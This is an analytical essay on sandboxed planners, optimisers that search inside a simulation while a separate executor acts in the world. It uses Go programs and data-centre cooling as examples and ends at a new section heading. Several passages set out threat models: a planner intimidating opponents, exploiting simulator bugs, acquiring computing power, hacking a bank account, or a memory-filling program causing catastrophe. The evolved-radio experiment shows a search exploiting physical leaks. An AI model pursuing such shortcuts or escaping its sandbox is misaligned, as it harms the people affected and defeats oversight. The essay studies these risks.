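# Sandboxed planners: narrow optimisers that plan in a simulation and have their output carried out in the world

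## What is a sandboxed planner, and what are its parts?

A sandboxed planner is a computer system that searches for the best plan inside a simulation and then passes that plan to a separate part, which carries it out in the real world. The part that searches is an optimiser, a program that gives many candidate plans a numerical score and keeps the highest. The part that carries out the plan does no planning, and may be a valve controller, a script that places orders, or a person following instructions. The term is not standard, but the arrangement is fairly common. Chess engines work this way when somebody plays their moves on a real board, and so do some systems that run cooling plants.

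AI safety researchers are interested in this pattern because Go programs win only by playing Go. A program that picks moves in order to win could in principle bribe or frighten its opponent, which might well be easier than outplaying a strong one. The usual explanation is that bribes don't exist in the simulation where the program searches for its moves. It is much less clear how far this explanation applies to stronger searches and to simulations of messier things than a board game.

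### Five parts and some notation

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Korea Times (2016) reported that DeepMind's lead programmer, Aja Huang, placed the stones for AlphaGo. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report describes Huang transferring moves in both directions between the program and the real board.

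The match had all five parts of a sandboxed planner. The *objective* is the rule that scores outcomes, here a win or a loss. The *simulation* is the model in which the program tries out moves, here the rules of Go and an imaginary board. The *search* selects which imaginary games to examine and picks a move based on them. The *output* is that move, a single point on the grid. The *executor* carries out the output in the world, as Huang did by placing AlphaGo's stones on the real board.

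*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, traces a method called Monte Carlo tree search from AlphaGo to its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero a perfect copy of the rules and little else. AlphaZero uses the rules to produce the position that follows each move, to determine when a game is over, and to score the final position as +1, 0 or −1, so one short piece of code supplies both the simulation and the objective. A neural network, trained on the program's games against itself, estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search plays out lines from the current position, favouring moves that it has seldom visited, that the network rates as promising, and that have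 led to good positions so far. In match play, the program returns the move it visited most often.

Let *a* stand for a plan, M for the simulation and U for the objective. M(a) is the outcome of the plan in the simulation, and U(M(a)) is the score of that outcome. The planner returns the plan *a* that maximises U(M(a)). The executor then carries out *a* in the world, W, and the outcome there is W(a). (M also needs a starting point, such as the current board or the latest sensor readings, which the notation leaves out.) W does not appear in the quantity that the planner maximises. The difference between M(a) and W(a) is the sim-to-real gap. In Go there is almost no gap, because stones behave the same way on the simulated board as on the real one.

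"Maximises" is an idealisation, since a real search looks at a tiny fraction of the possible plans and can miss the best one. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee, after commentators had noted Lee's brilliant move 78 and the program's mistake at move 79. The rules of Go are simple and complete, so the fault was almost certainly in the search or the estimates that guided it, rather than in M.

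Outside board games, M is rarely exact. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, points out that AlphaZero has to construct each future position explicitly, which is trivial for chess but extremely hard for a robot in an unfamiliar building. One way around this is to learn M from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which received no rules and still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. Its learned model predicts only the quantities the search needs: the reward, the value of a position and the choice of move. Because the model is learned rather than written by hand, nobody can tell what it contains by reading it.

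### A data centre as the running example

Cooling uses around 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Trying to reduce this by trial and error in a live data centre is risky. Meta (2022) explained that a single miscalculation could cause a power loss, so it built a digital simulator of its cooling systems to test control policies before using them.

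*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system Google has run that is very close to this pattern. Every five minutes, neural networks receive a snapshot from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also satisfies a set of safety constraints. A local controller in the building checks the instructions against its own constraints and carries them out. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, and the human operators who carried them out found this too much work. The 2018 version mainly changed the executor, and over nine months the improvement on the historical baseline grew from 12% to around 30%.

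A plan can be a list of settings or a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. The notation covers both. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that policies from its simulator cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* calls policies of this kind hardly deployable in real data centres, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's pilot.

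The rest of the discussion uses an imaginary, simpler data centre. A plan is one day's schedule of valve and pump settings. M is a program that models heat, water and air in the building. U is the negative of the energy used, minus a heavy penalty if any server overheats. A controller applies the plan's settings to the real valves and pumps. Three things can be wrong with this set-up, each in a different way.

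Suppose first that the simulation has a bug. It advances one second at a time and rounds each pump's energy use in that second to the nearest watt-hour. A pump drawing 1.5 kilowatts uses about 0.4 watt-hours in a second, which rounds to zero. A plan that runs two hundred small pumps at that power appears to use no energy for cooling in M, but it draws 300 kilowatts in W. This is an *inside shortcut*, a way of scoring well in the simulation that the designers did not intend. The search can find it without any notion of cheating, because the plan has a high score.

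An *outside shortcut* is a way of reaching the goal that exists in the world but has no counterpart in the simulation. For example, servers use more electricity than their cooling does, so the surest way to cut the bill is to persuade the staff to switch the servers off. But M contains no staff, so even if the plan had room for a note to the operators, a persuasive note would get the same score as a blank one.

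If M tracks temperature and energy but leaves out moisture, that is an *omission*. A plan that draws in cold, damp night air may then score very well, but the circuit boards corrode over the following months. Corrosion does not affect the plan's score, so the search selects neither for it nor against it.

### Four meanings of "narrow"

A planner like this is narrow, but "narrow" can refer to at least four properties, and arguments about safety go wrong when they confuse one with another.

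A planner can be narrow because it has few possible outputs. In Go, AlphaZero chooses from 362 moves, one for each point on the 19 × 19 board plus the pass. For chess, Silver and colleagues encoded 4,672 moves and set the probability of illegal ones to zero. Neither list includes actions outside the game, such as threatening the opponent. The number of outputs is a crude measure of narrowness, though, since Google's cooling system chooses among billions of possible actions, all of which adjust cooling equipment.

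Alternatively, the planner's simulation, M, may cover only a small part of the world. For Go, M contains only a board and stones, and for the data centre it contains only pipes, air and heat.

The planner can also be narrow in that its objective applies only to simulated states. U takes M(a) as its input, so the planner can compute the score before anything happens in the building. By contrast, a thermostat that learns by trial and error from the real electricity meter has very few outputs and no simulation, but its score depends on W.

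Finally, a planner may lack *self-location*, the knowledge that it is a particular program on a particular computer and that its outputs affect the world. This is different from thin coverage. A detailed M could include the building, the computer room, and even a machine running a planning program, without marking that machine as the one doing the search.

A system can easily be narrow in one of these four ways without being narrow in the others. For example, a system that knows most of what is on the internet but may only answer yes or no has few possible outputs, but isn't narrow in any of the other three ways. Adding a free-text field to the data-centre planner would give it an astronomical number of possible outputs without expanding what its simulation covers.

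The last two properties are close to a distinction that Skalse (2019) drew in *Two senses of “optimizer”* between a *solver*, which computes an answer to a formally stated optimisation problem, and a *world optimiser*, which acts on its surroundings to bring about a certain state of them. Skalse's example of a solver is a program for linear programming, the mathematics of maximising a sum under constraints. If its output were connected to some environment, there would be no reason to expect it to push that environment in any particular direction, unless the connection were a creative one. By contrast, a simple learning agent that works from a table of past rewards comes to push its environment systematically, even though it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. The distinction is also separate from power. Skalse notes that a computer that only solves linear programs might be a better solver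 than one that also tries to stop people from turning it off.

A sandboxed planner is exactly the creative connection. Its search is a solver, but M resembles the world closely enough, and the executor carries out plans faithfully enough, that plans with good scores tend to have the matching effects in W. One commenter on Skalse's post argued that if you write the dynamics of the world as a logical formula and ask an extremely powerful solver for actions that achieve some goal, the result looks a lot like a world optimiser. That seems right for the whole assembly, including the executor, but it leaves open whether the search itself selects plans for any effect outside the simulation.

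### Outside the environment and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the standard picture of an agent that stands outside its environment. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her own decision is a fact about that environment. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so things in the environment can change her.

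That last point causes trouble even in a trivial choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour. If the agent takes the $5, then the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, because a false premise implies anything. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, the agent can prove that statement in advance, and so it takes the $5. A sandboxed planner doesn't have this problem, because it computes each option's score and compares the two.

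With respect to M, then, the search is in Alexei's position. The theoretical model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and which no computer can run. A Go program achieves the same clean separation in a form that computers can run, by making the environment small. But the computer that runs the search is in W, where it draws power and gives off heat, so in that respect it is as embedded as Emmy.

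### Tools, oracles and genies

The closest concept to the sandboxed planner in the older literature is "tool AI". *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn. The best-known statement of the idea is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which criticised the institute, a research charity, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking anybody into taking it would serve. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in practically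 all existing software, and so can freely choose what the software does with the calculation.

Karnofsky's first step is the planner's search and the second is roughly the executor, but his distinction between tools and agents depends on who carries out the plan. By this test, Google's cooling system was a tool in 2016 and became an agent in 2018, when the controller took over from the operators. Whether the search is sandboxed depends on what goes into the score, which can stay the same when the executor changes, although a human executor can refuse to carry out the plan.

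Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a fuller set of terms, which Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises. An *oracle* only answers questions, and a pocket calculator counts as a narrow oracle that is already superintelligent. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world, potentially towards long-range ends. The fourth kind is a *tool*, and Bostrom warned that a powerful enough search inside one might start to behave like an agent. The search half of a sandboxed planner is an oracle for a single type of question, which *a* maximises U(M(a)). With an executor added, the planner resembles a genie, and if it also runs every five minutes without being asked, it moves closer to being a sovereign. Grace also quotes an old objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that even an oracle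 needs goals, because finding a good answer among all possible answers takes a great deal of optimisation. That makes the oracle a solver in Skalse's terms, but showing that it is a world optimiser would take a further argument.

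## Why would a planner ignore shortcuts that its simulation does not contain?

### Logical chess and real-world chess

*Logical game* (Yudkowsky, 2021) distinguishes two games that are both called chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the board when nobody is looking. Logical chess has only the mathematical structure of the game. Its universe consists of a board and two players who stand outside the board, and its laws of physics are the rules of chess. Because nothing in that universe could be a bribe, logical chess has no rule against bribery.

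Yudkowsky describes real-world chess as a *rich* domain and logical chess as not rich. Roughly, a domain is rich if people can't search through all of its best strategies and can't use what they know about its workings to rule out outcomes. Chess has far too many possible games to search, but anybody who knows the rules of logical chess can be certain that no sequence of moves will ever put three kings on the board. Such guarantees are rare in the real world because everything interacts with everything else, even if only as weakly as a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks we generally have to imagine a logical game, such as logical tic-tac-toe, to find an indisputably narrow domain, since even a real game of tic-tac-toe involves an opponent who might take a bribe to lose.

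The pebble's pull on the Moon is no use to anybody, so interaction alone does not amount to a strategy. Still, it seems right that almost all real-world domains are rich, and this has an awkward consequence for sandboxed planners. Once somebody connects the output to the world, some outputs will probably set off an outside shortcut, whatever the simulation contains. The case for safety has to be that the search has no tendency to pick those outputs. It needs four premises:

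- The planner computes a plan's score from M(a) and from nothing else.
- M does not represent the outside shortcut.
- The search picks plans by their scores and breaks ties in some arbitrary way.
- Whether a plan sets off the shortcut has nothing to do with its score.

If all four conditions hold, the planner returns a plan that is no more likely to trigger the shortcut than one chosen at random. The first three conditions describe the program. The fourth concerns how the program's scores relate to events in the world, and it is the easiest to overlook.

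### Threats on a Go board

AlphaGo could have threatened Lee Sedol without breaking the rules of Go. Stones on the board can form letters, a frightening enough message might make an opponent resign, and a resignation counts as a win. The moves needed are all among the 362 on the program's list, so the shortness of the list does not explain why AlphaGo never spells out a threat.

A shortage of computing power does not explain it either. As a Monte Carlo tree search examines more lines, its choices approach perfect play in the game it simulates, so unlimited computing power would give AlphaGo perfect play at logical Go. The opponent in that game is another Go player that does not react to threats spelled out on the board. A larger board, with room for finer lettering, would make no difference, because the score of any position in M depends only on who is going to win from there.

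Spelling out the message would usually lower the program's score, because stones placed to form letters are mostly wasted. But suppose it did not. A program with unlimited computing power and a won position might find that ten different moves all lead to a certain win, and so all score +1. If the message needed twenty particular moves in a particular order, and ten moves tied each time, choosing randomly among them would spell the message in about one in 10²⁰ games.

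AlphaGo's lack of a language in which to make threats is part of the same explanation, since M leaves language out. Whether threats are a bad way to win at Go depends on the opponent in the simulation. If programmers trained AlphaGo against an accurate simulation of a human, one who feels fear and sometimes resigns, intimidation would raise the score. The program would then probably learn to intimidate, especially if the simulated human never got used to it, even though its objective and list of moves would be the same as before.

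Somebody might even have a good reason to add a model of the opponent's mind to M, because it may make planning easier, even though it also brings in the shortcut. If the program can compute the opponent's replies, Go becomes a one-player puzzle of finding a sequence of moves that beats this opponent. As long as games are not too long, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly by running the simulation, so the puzzle is in the complexity class NP. Ordinary Go, where a strategy has to work against every possible reply, is PSPACE-hard. This means that, as the board grows, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP.

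A planner needs no special cunning to find a bad solution that its model contains. *AI Risk Demos* uses Monte Carlo tree search in a small grid world to argue that the most straightforward methods predictably produce such solutions, so evil intent doesn't need to be part of the explanation.

### Indifference

The Go example illustrates a general result. The search compares two plans, *a* and *b*, by comparing U(M(a)) with U(M(b)). If M(a) = M(b), the two scores are equal and the planner is indifferent between the plans, however much W(a) and W(b) differ. This holds even if one plan would lead to a bribe and the other would leave the data centre running as usual.

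The result requires only equal scores, not identical outcomes in M. For example, two cooling schedules may move heat around the building in quite different ways and still get the same score.

An indifferent planner does not avoid outside shortcuts, though. The search favours neither note, so whether the data-centre operators get the persuasive one or the blank one depends on how the program breaks ties. It might keep the first plan it found, for example. How reassuring this is depends on how often an indifferent planner will hit on an outside shortcut by accident.

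### One plan in a million

Suppose that a rare rhythm of valve movements makes the pipes in the data centre bang so loudly that frightened staff switch the servers off. This is an outside shortcut, because it lowers the electricity bill through noise and staff, neither of which M contains. Suppose also that one plan in a million has this effect, and that a plan's score is unrelated to whether it does.

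If the planner examines a billion plans, about a thousand of them will make the pipes bang. The scores carry no information about banging, so the top-scoring plan is equally likely to be any of the billion, and the chance that it makes the pipes bang is one in a million. A more thorough search finds more plans of both kinds in the same proportion, so the chance stays at one in a million.

Suppose instead that the simulation includes the noise, the staff and the switch, and that turning the servers off saves more energy than any cooling plan could. The planner then returns a plan that bangs whenever it has examined at least one. If *p* is the share of plans that bang and N is the number of plans examined, the probability that it returns such a plan is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

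| Plans examined | Chance of returning a plan that bangs: shortcut absent from M and unrelated to the score | Chance of returning a plan that bangs: shortcut in M and worth more than anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 99.995% |

A thorough search will exploit even a very slight advantage from the shortcut if that advantage shows up in the score. Suppose the ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bang adds only 0.01. Among a billion plans, about a thousand bang, and around ten of those have an ordinary score above 0.99. The bonus lifts these ten above 1, which no plan without a bang can exceed, so the probability that the planner returns a plan that bangs is still above 99.99%.

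A planner that runs every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, produces 105,120 plans a year. If each run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making the pipes bang, the chance of at least one bang in a year is about 10%. That may be tolerable for a loud noise. For something much worse, the designers would need either a much smaller *p* or a separate check on the plans.

### When the good plans are the ones with outside effects

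This all assumes that banging is unrelated to the score. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of plans with score *s* that set off the shortcut. The chance that the planner sets it off is the average of *q* over the scores of the plans it returns. If *q* is the same at every score, this average is *p*. If *q* varies with the score, the chance depends on how hard the planner searches. A harder search returns plans with higher scores, so as the search improves, *q* at the very top of the range matters more and more, and the average over all plans stops mattering.

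Perhaps the pipes bang when many valves close at once, and closing them together also saves pumping energy. In the extreme case, the plans that make the pipes bang are exactly the highest-scoring millionth of all plans. The planner then returns one of them whenever it has examined at least one, with the probabilities shown in the right-hand column of the table. So a planner that has no representation of noise or staff sets off the shortcut as reliably as one that models it and gains by it. The indifference result still holds, because the planner would be indifferent between a noisy plan and a quiet one with the same outcome in M, but nearly all the quiet plans have lower scores.

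A weaker connection has a weaker effect. If the only plans that bang are one in a thousand of those in the top thousandth, spread evenly among them, the overall share is still one in a million. A search that examines ten thousand plans will almost certainly return one from the top thousandth, so the risk rises to one in a thousand, and examining more plans does not raise it further.

The connection can also run the other way. Spelling out threats with Go stones wastes moves, so q falls towards zero among the highest-scoring plans, and a stronger program is less likely to do it than a weak one. Both directions can occur in the same game, since strong moves presumably unnerve human opponents. In that sense, chess programs already intimidate people more as they improve, but only through the quality of their play.

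Engineers who tested ten thousand random schedules in the real building would therefore have about a 99% chance of hearing nothing, even if every one of the very best schedules made the pipes bang. To find out what the planner will do, they have to test the kind of plans it returns.

The outside effects likely to go along with high scores are presumably those that share a cause with the score, as the noise and the energy saving both come from the valves closing suddenly. Such effects could be serious, but they will tend to be side effects of doing the simulated task unusually well or in an unusual way. It's hard to see how an elaborate scheme to bribe the staff could have the same cause as an efficient flow of water. Such a scheme has many steps that have to fit together, which normally takes something that selects for the result.

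### Two descriptions and two levels

People who expect a strong planner to scheme in this way often picture a physical program trying to bring a physical computer into a certain state, for example by getting a large number into the memory cell that holds the score. If that is its goal, the outside world matters a great deal, because it might help to break into other computers for more power or to tamper with the memory cell.

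There is another description of the same machine, in which one abstract computation searches for high values of another. The outside world is then irrelevant, because nothing that happens to a computer can change the value of U(M(a)). If you work out 7 × 8 on paper and somebody alters the 56 to a 57, the paper is different but the product isn't. While the hardware works properly, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour on ordinary plans, and they come apart only for a plan that would tamper with the machine. A sandboxed planner scores that plan by running it through M, which contains no memory cell to tamper with, so the abstract description is the better guide to what it will choose. (A physical leak, in which something outside disturbs the scores as the computer works them out, would spoil this.)

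In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) and the discussion under it, Steven Byrnes distinguishes "Algorithm Land", which contains variables and functions, from the "Real World", which contains atoms. Every running program is in both, but what is important in one is usually trivial in the other. A brilliant chess move in Algorithm Land is, physically, a few transistors switching on and off. If a program used its memory chips to broadcast manipulative radio signals, that would be a momentous event in the Real World but a meaningless string of operations in Algorithm Land.

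Byrnes also separated two levels of optimisation. At Level 1, a system first does something useful only by chance, but then tends to repeat it, as a population of bacteria does. At Level 2, foresight makes the useful action more likely than chance from the start, as in human planning. A chess program has Level 2 optimisation, but it searches only through causes and effects in Algorithm Land. In the classic disaster stories, a program meant to maximise the number in some register overwrites the register, then seizes the building and the power grid so that nobody can turn it off. All of those steps depend on causes and effects in the Real World, and Byrnes thought they would be astronomically unlikely without Level 2 optimisation there.

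Level 1 can still achieve more than this might suggest. Suppose a plan needs three lucky steps, each with odds of one in a million. A system that has to get all three at once will succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. If each step is rewarded separately and the system keeps what has worked, it needs only about three million tries. One of Byrnes's critics described a similar case, in which a program fills its memory with zeros. By chance, the program finds a security hole that gives it access to more memory, then the network connection, and then a way to make other computers send it zeros, which overloads the internet. A few steps later it is producing enough radiation to kill everything on Earth. The critic admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution is also a simple process and has produced very complicated results.

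In both examples, though, the score comes from the world. The imaginary program counts zeros in physical memory, so each lucky accident brings it more of them, and evolution keeps whatever survives. In the data-centre planner, a candidate plan that would open a network connection if carried out gets only the score that M assigns to it, so the search doesn't favour it for opening the connection. Evolution is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a process is safe because it doesn't know that it exists, but not to the four premises, because it violates the first.

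Byrnes's own proposal relied more on missing self-knowledge. It described an oracle that learns a model of almost everything from the internet, but with nothing in the model labelled "me". Byrnes argued that manipulation and self-preservation would be impossible for such a system. One commenter agreed that it would probably be safe in this respect, but thought that nobody had any idea how to build it, or how to tell in advance whether a system would turn out that way. A planner whose M contains only pipes and air avoids this difficulty, because M contains nothing that the planner could recognise as itself.

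Another commenter on Byrnes's post attributed the danger to agents, meaning things that choose actions by their predicted consequences. An agent in this sense needs a set of available actions, a model in which the action can vary, and a criterion for judging the results. The data-centre planner has all three, so a defence of it can't rest on denying that it is an agent, but all the consequences it predicts are in M.

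### Is every solver a world optimiser?

*Two senses of “optimizer”* considers a similar objection to Skalse's distinction between solvers and world optimisers. The objection is that a computer has no sharp boundary, so a solver is just a world optimiser whose target is the state of its own computer. Skalse answers with the pair of linear-program solvers described earlier. The one that tries to stop people from turning it off is optimising the state of the computer it runs on, and the other is not, even though both are physical systems.

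One commenter argued that nobody ever runs an algorithm itself, only a physical process that mirrors it, and that engineers have to keep the process matching the algorithm. On this view, every solver is really a world optimiser behind guardrails, and guardrails can fail. Skalse accepted that solvers can leak, but said that people should examine how much they leak in each case instead of dropping the distinction between solvers and world optimisers. Another commenter added that a world optimiser systematically brings about some particular state of its surroundings, so a computer does not count as one merely because it warms the room it stands in.

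That seems to be the right test. A failed guardrail lets the computation affect the world, or the world affect the computation. The solver becomes a world optimiser only if the leak also makes some candidates score better because of what they do outside the simulation. The critic has given good reasons to expect leaks, but still needs to argue that they would affect scores in this way.

Another worry in the same discussion is that, although a solver will not usually rewrite itself as a world optimiser, a training procedure that adjusts the program from outside might turn it into one. That would break the third premise, because the trained program might then select its outputs by something other than the score its designers intended. This is more of a concern for a planner that is itself a trained network than for a hand-written search.

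### Is a chess program trying to win?

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* starts from similar observations but reaches a stronger conclusion, that a chess program is not trying to win at all. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It does not look for more games to win, set traps for weak players, or answer an illegal move with one of its own. "Trying to win" describes its choices among legal moves very well, but many different goals would lead to the same legal moves and differ on everything else. Training on chess gives the program no reason to end up with a goal that would also favour bribery. If anything, using part of the network to deal with the world beyond the board would waste capacity.

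The post was partly a response to *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that its chess example was only meant to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at thinking, or will never pursue a goal over a long time. The post's author suspected that many people at least tacitly believe that enough optimisation would make even a chess program dangerous, but the staff member had never heard anyone say so.

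The staff member and the author disagreed about why chess programs are safe. The staff member thought it was because they have very few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. The author thought the number of outputs was the wrong criterion and that the narrow training environment mattered instead. The author believed a large language model could get good at chess without acquiring any desire to win, because its training would not reward that desire.

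The argument about goals seems to be mostly about wording. Both sides could accept that the program selects moves that win in M and selects nothing for its effects in W. Whether this counts as "trying to win" depends on whether you mean winning in M or in W.

The argument about outputs has more substance. A short list of harmless outputs limits the damage a planner can do, whatever its reasons for choosing among them, and where designers can have such a list it is a better guarantee than indifference. But it can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain the absence of threats in Go, since those threats would consist entirely of permitted moves. It also fits badly with the staff member's tentative guess that the vast majority of theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, are basically safe even under strong optimisation. Nobody can check every possible proof in advance,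 because there are infinitely many. If theorem provers are safe, the likelier reason is that a proof's score depends on whether it is valid and not on what happens to the people who read it.

### Would the planner want a faster computer?

More computing power is useful for almost any task. One objection is therefore that even a planner that cares only about M would find better plans on a bigger computer, and so has a reason to get one. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Skalse quotes, Bostrom similarly suggested that software with a sophisticated enough search might begin by planning the search itself, and that its plan might start with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that the passage doesn't explain how a powerful solver becomes a world optimiser.

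The planner would do better with more computing power, but this fact cannot affect its choice. Let f(M, U, c) be the plan that the search returns after examining *c* candidates, with any random choices fixed in advance. This is a mathematical function, so its value at *c* = one million is the same whatever happens outside the computer. If the program somehow got its operators to buy more hardware, they could compute f(M, U, one billion), which would probably be a better plan, but the value at one million would not change. Among the million candidates, a plan that includes steps to influence the operators gains nothing from those steps, because M contains no operators and no hardware for them to buy. The steps are wasted effort, so a computer that runs the search accurately will discard the plan.

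The planner's search compares plans with one another. Its computing budget is the same for all of them, so the budget doesn't affect how they compare. It can seem oddly fatalistic that the planner doesn't try to get a bigger computer, but that impression comes from imagining it as a person who wants a good answer and looks for ways to get it.

The reply stops working if the designers let the program improve its own search and judge the improvements by elapsed time. A commenter on Skalse's post imagined an optimiser that looks for whichever program will produce the answer soonest. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and order extra hardware, and still deliver the answer sooner than an ordinary calculation on the old machine. Elapsed time is a fact about W, so this optimiser's score depends on the world, and it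 would rate that candidate above the ordinary calculation. The same commenter suggested estimating each program's speed with a fixed formula, much as computer scientists count the steps in an algorithm, and optimising the estimate. Extra hardware would not improve the estimate, because it would not change the number of steps.

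## Can the hardware let the outside world into the simulation?

The case for indifference treats a plan's score as the value of a mathematical function. But a computer is a physical object that only approximates such a function, and heat, a worn memory chip or a nearby transmitter can change what it does. If influences like these affect the scores, the planner no longer scores plans by M(a) alone, so the first of the four premises fails.

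### No algorithm runs in the abstract

Under *Two senses of “optimizer”*, a critic objected that only a physical process ever runs, and gave the example of a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The critic argued that the computer contains only physical patterns that stand for the solver's algorithm and variables, and that it really rearranges the matter it is in contact with. In the critic's view, engineers never reduce the leakage to zero.

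Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a perfect tic-tac-toe program can't surprise a competent player only as long as the program can't use its circuits to affect anything besides the game.

Skalse replies that people should examine how much a given solver leaks, but doesn't say what they should look for. *The ground of optimization* helps by defining an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A working solver fits this definition, because the memory cells that hold its answer end up holding a solution whichever guess it starts from. The solver also warms the room, but that doesn't count as optimising the temperature, because the solver does nothing to make up for the lost heat if somebody opens a window. So the critic is right that a solver optimises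 something physical, but it can be just a few memory cells.

Another commenter suggested that if the feedback comes from inside the computer, the process favours only states of the computer. The critic answered that all feedback is about the real world, because every calculation has to happen somewhere in it. That is true, but the feedback may still depend on only a very small part of the real world.

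### Outward and inward leaks

An *outward leak* is an effect of the computation on the world other than its intended output, such as heat or faint radio emissions. Every computer has outward leaks, and they could conceivably do harm. But if evaluating one plan makes the processor hum and evaluating another doesn't, the hum doesn't affect either plan's score, so the search has no tendency to produce it.

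An *inward leak* is a physical influence of the outside world on the computation or on the scores. The planner sees the score U(M(a)) + e, where e is the error that the leak introduces. If e doesn't depend on the plan, the planner just makes mistakes. For example, if one score in a billion comes out falsely enormous, a planner that examines a billion plans has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such score, in which case it will return a plan that is no better than a random one. Recalculating that plan's score would almost always expose the mistake.

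It is more serious if e depends on the plan, because the search will favour plans with a high e, as it favours anything else that raises the score. If evaluating a plan affects something outside the computer, and that effect raises the plan's score, the search can select for changes in the world. This requires a closed loop out of the computer and back that operates during the search, before the executor has done anything.

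The "0-optimizer" is a thought experiment about such a loop. Byrnes had asked a critic of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* for a catastrophe that a program could cause without using a model of the world to plan it. The critic described a program that fills memory with zeros and eventually produces deadly radiation. The program has only the information that memory exists and that it can read and write to it. Early in the story, it has filled all the memory it can reach, so by its original count it has finished. It continues only because the count then includes zeros from elsewhere. If it counted zeros in a simulated memory of a million cells, the count would stop at a million, and no accident with the network could raise it.

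The same critic recalled a real system that won a competition by taking so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran short. That system knew nothing about the other programs either, but it was scored in a contest on a shared computer, so harming its rivals raised its score.

Byrnes had already granted that programs always get some Level 1 optimisation through the real world, the kind that repeats lucky accidents, and argued that it is much easier to control than foresight. This seems to concede too much, because Byrnes also said that optimisation needs a causal path from "this action had that consequence" to taking the action more often. An accident outside the computer can't make the program more likely to repeat it unless its consequences get back in, so a program with no inward leaks doesn't have that path.

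### The evolved radio

Two experiments in electronics show what can happen when a search has an inward leak. Both used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation mostly from the better ones, with random changes. The algorithm ran on an ordinary PC, but the scores came from measurements of real circuits.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but this experiment left capacitors out. Each candidate was a way of connecting ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The PC set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds, and sampled the output 20 times over the next 2 milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the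 score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, and *k* is a constant. The term containing the frequencies rewards a steady frequency close to the target. The standalone *a* rewards any output, even noise. Layzell found this addition necessary because transistors are extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance, so evolution otherwise had nothing to build on.

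Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that a receiver needs. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near.

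*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, retells the story but leaves out the ten successful runs, which makes the radio seem like the only outcome.

The circuits also relied on other things in the laboratory. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used a path for current through the oscilloscope measuring them, and didn't work without it.

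These circuits used what was already there, and none of them changed the PCs or the soldering iron to score better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a search will exploit an inward leak, but much weaker evidence that it will find a loop and start changing its surroundings.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

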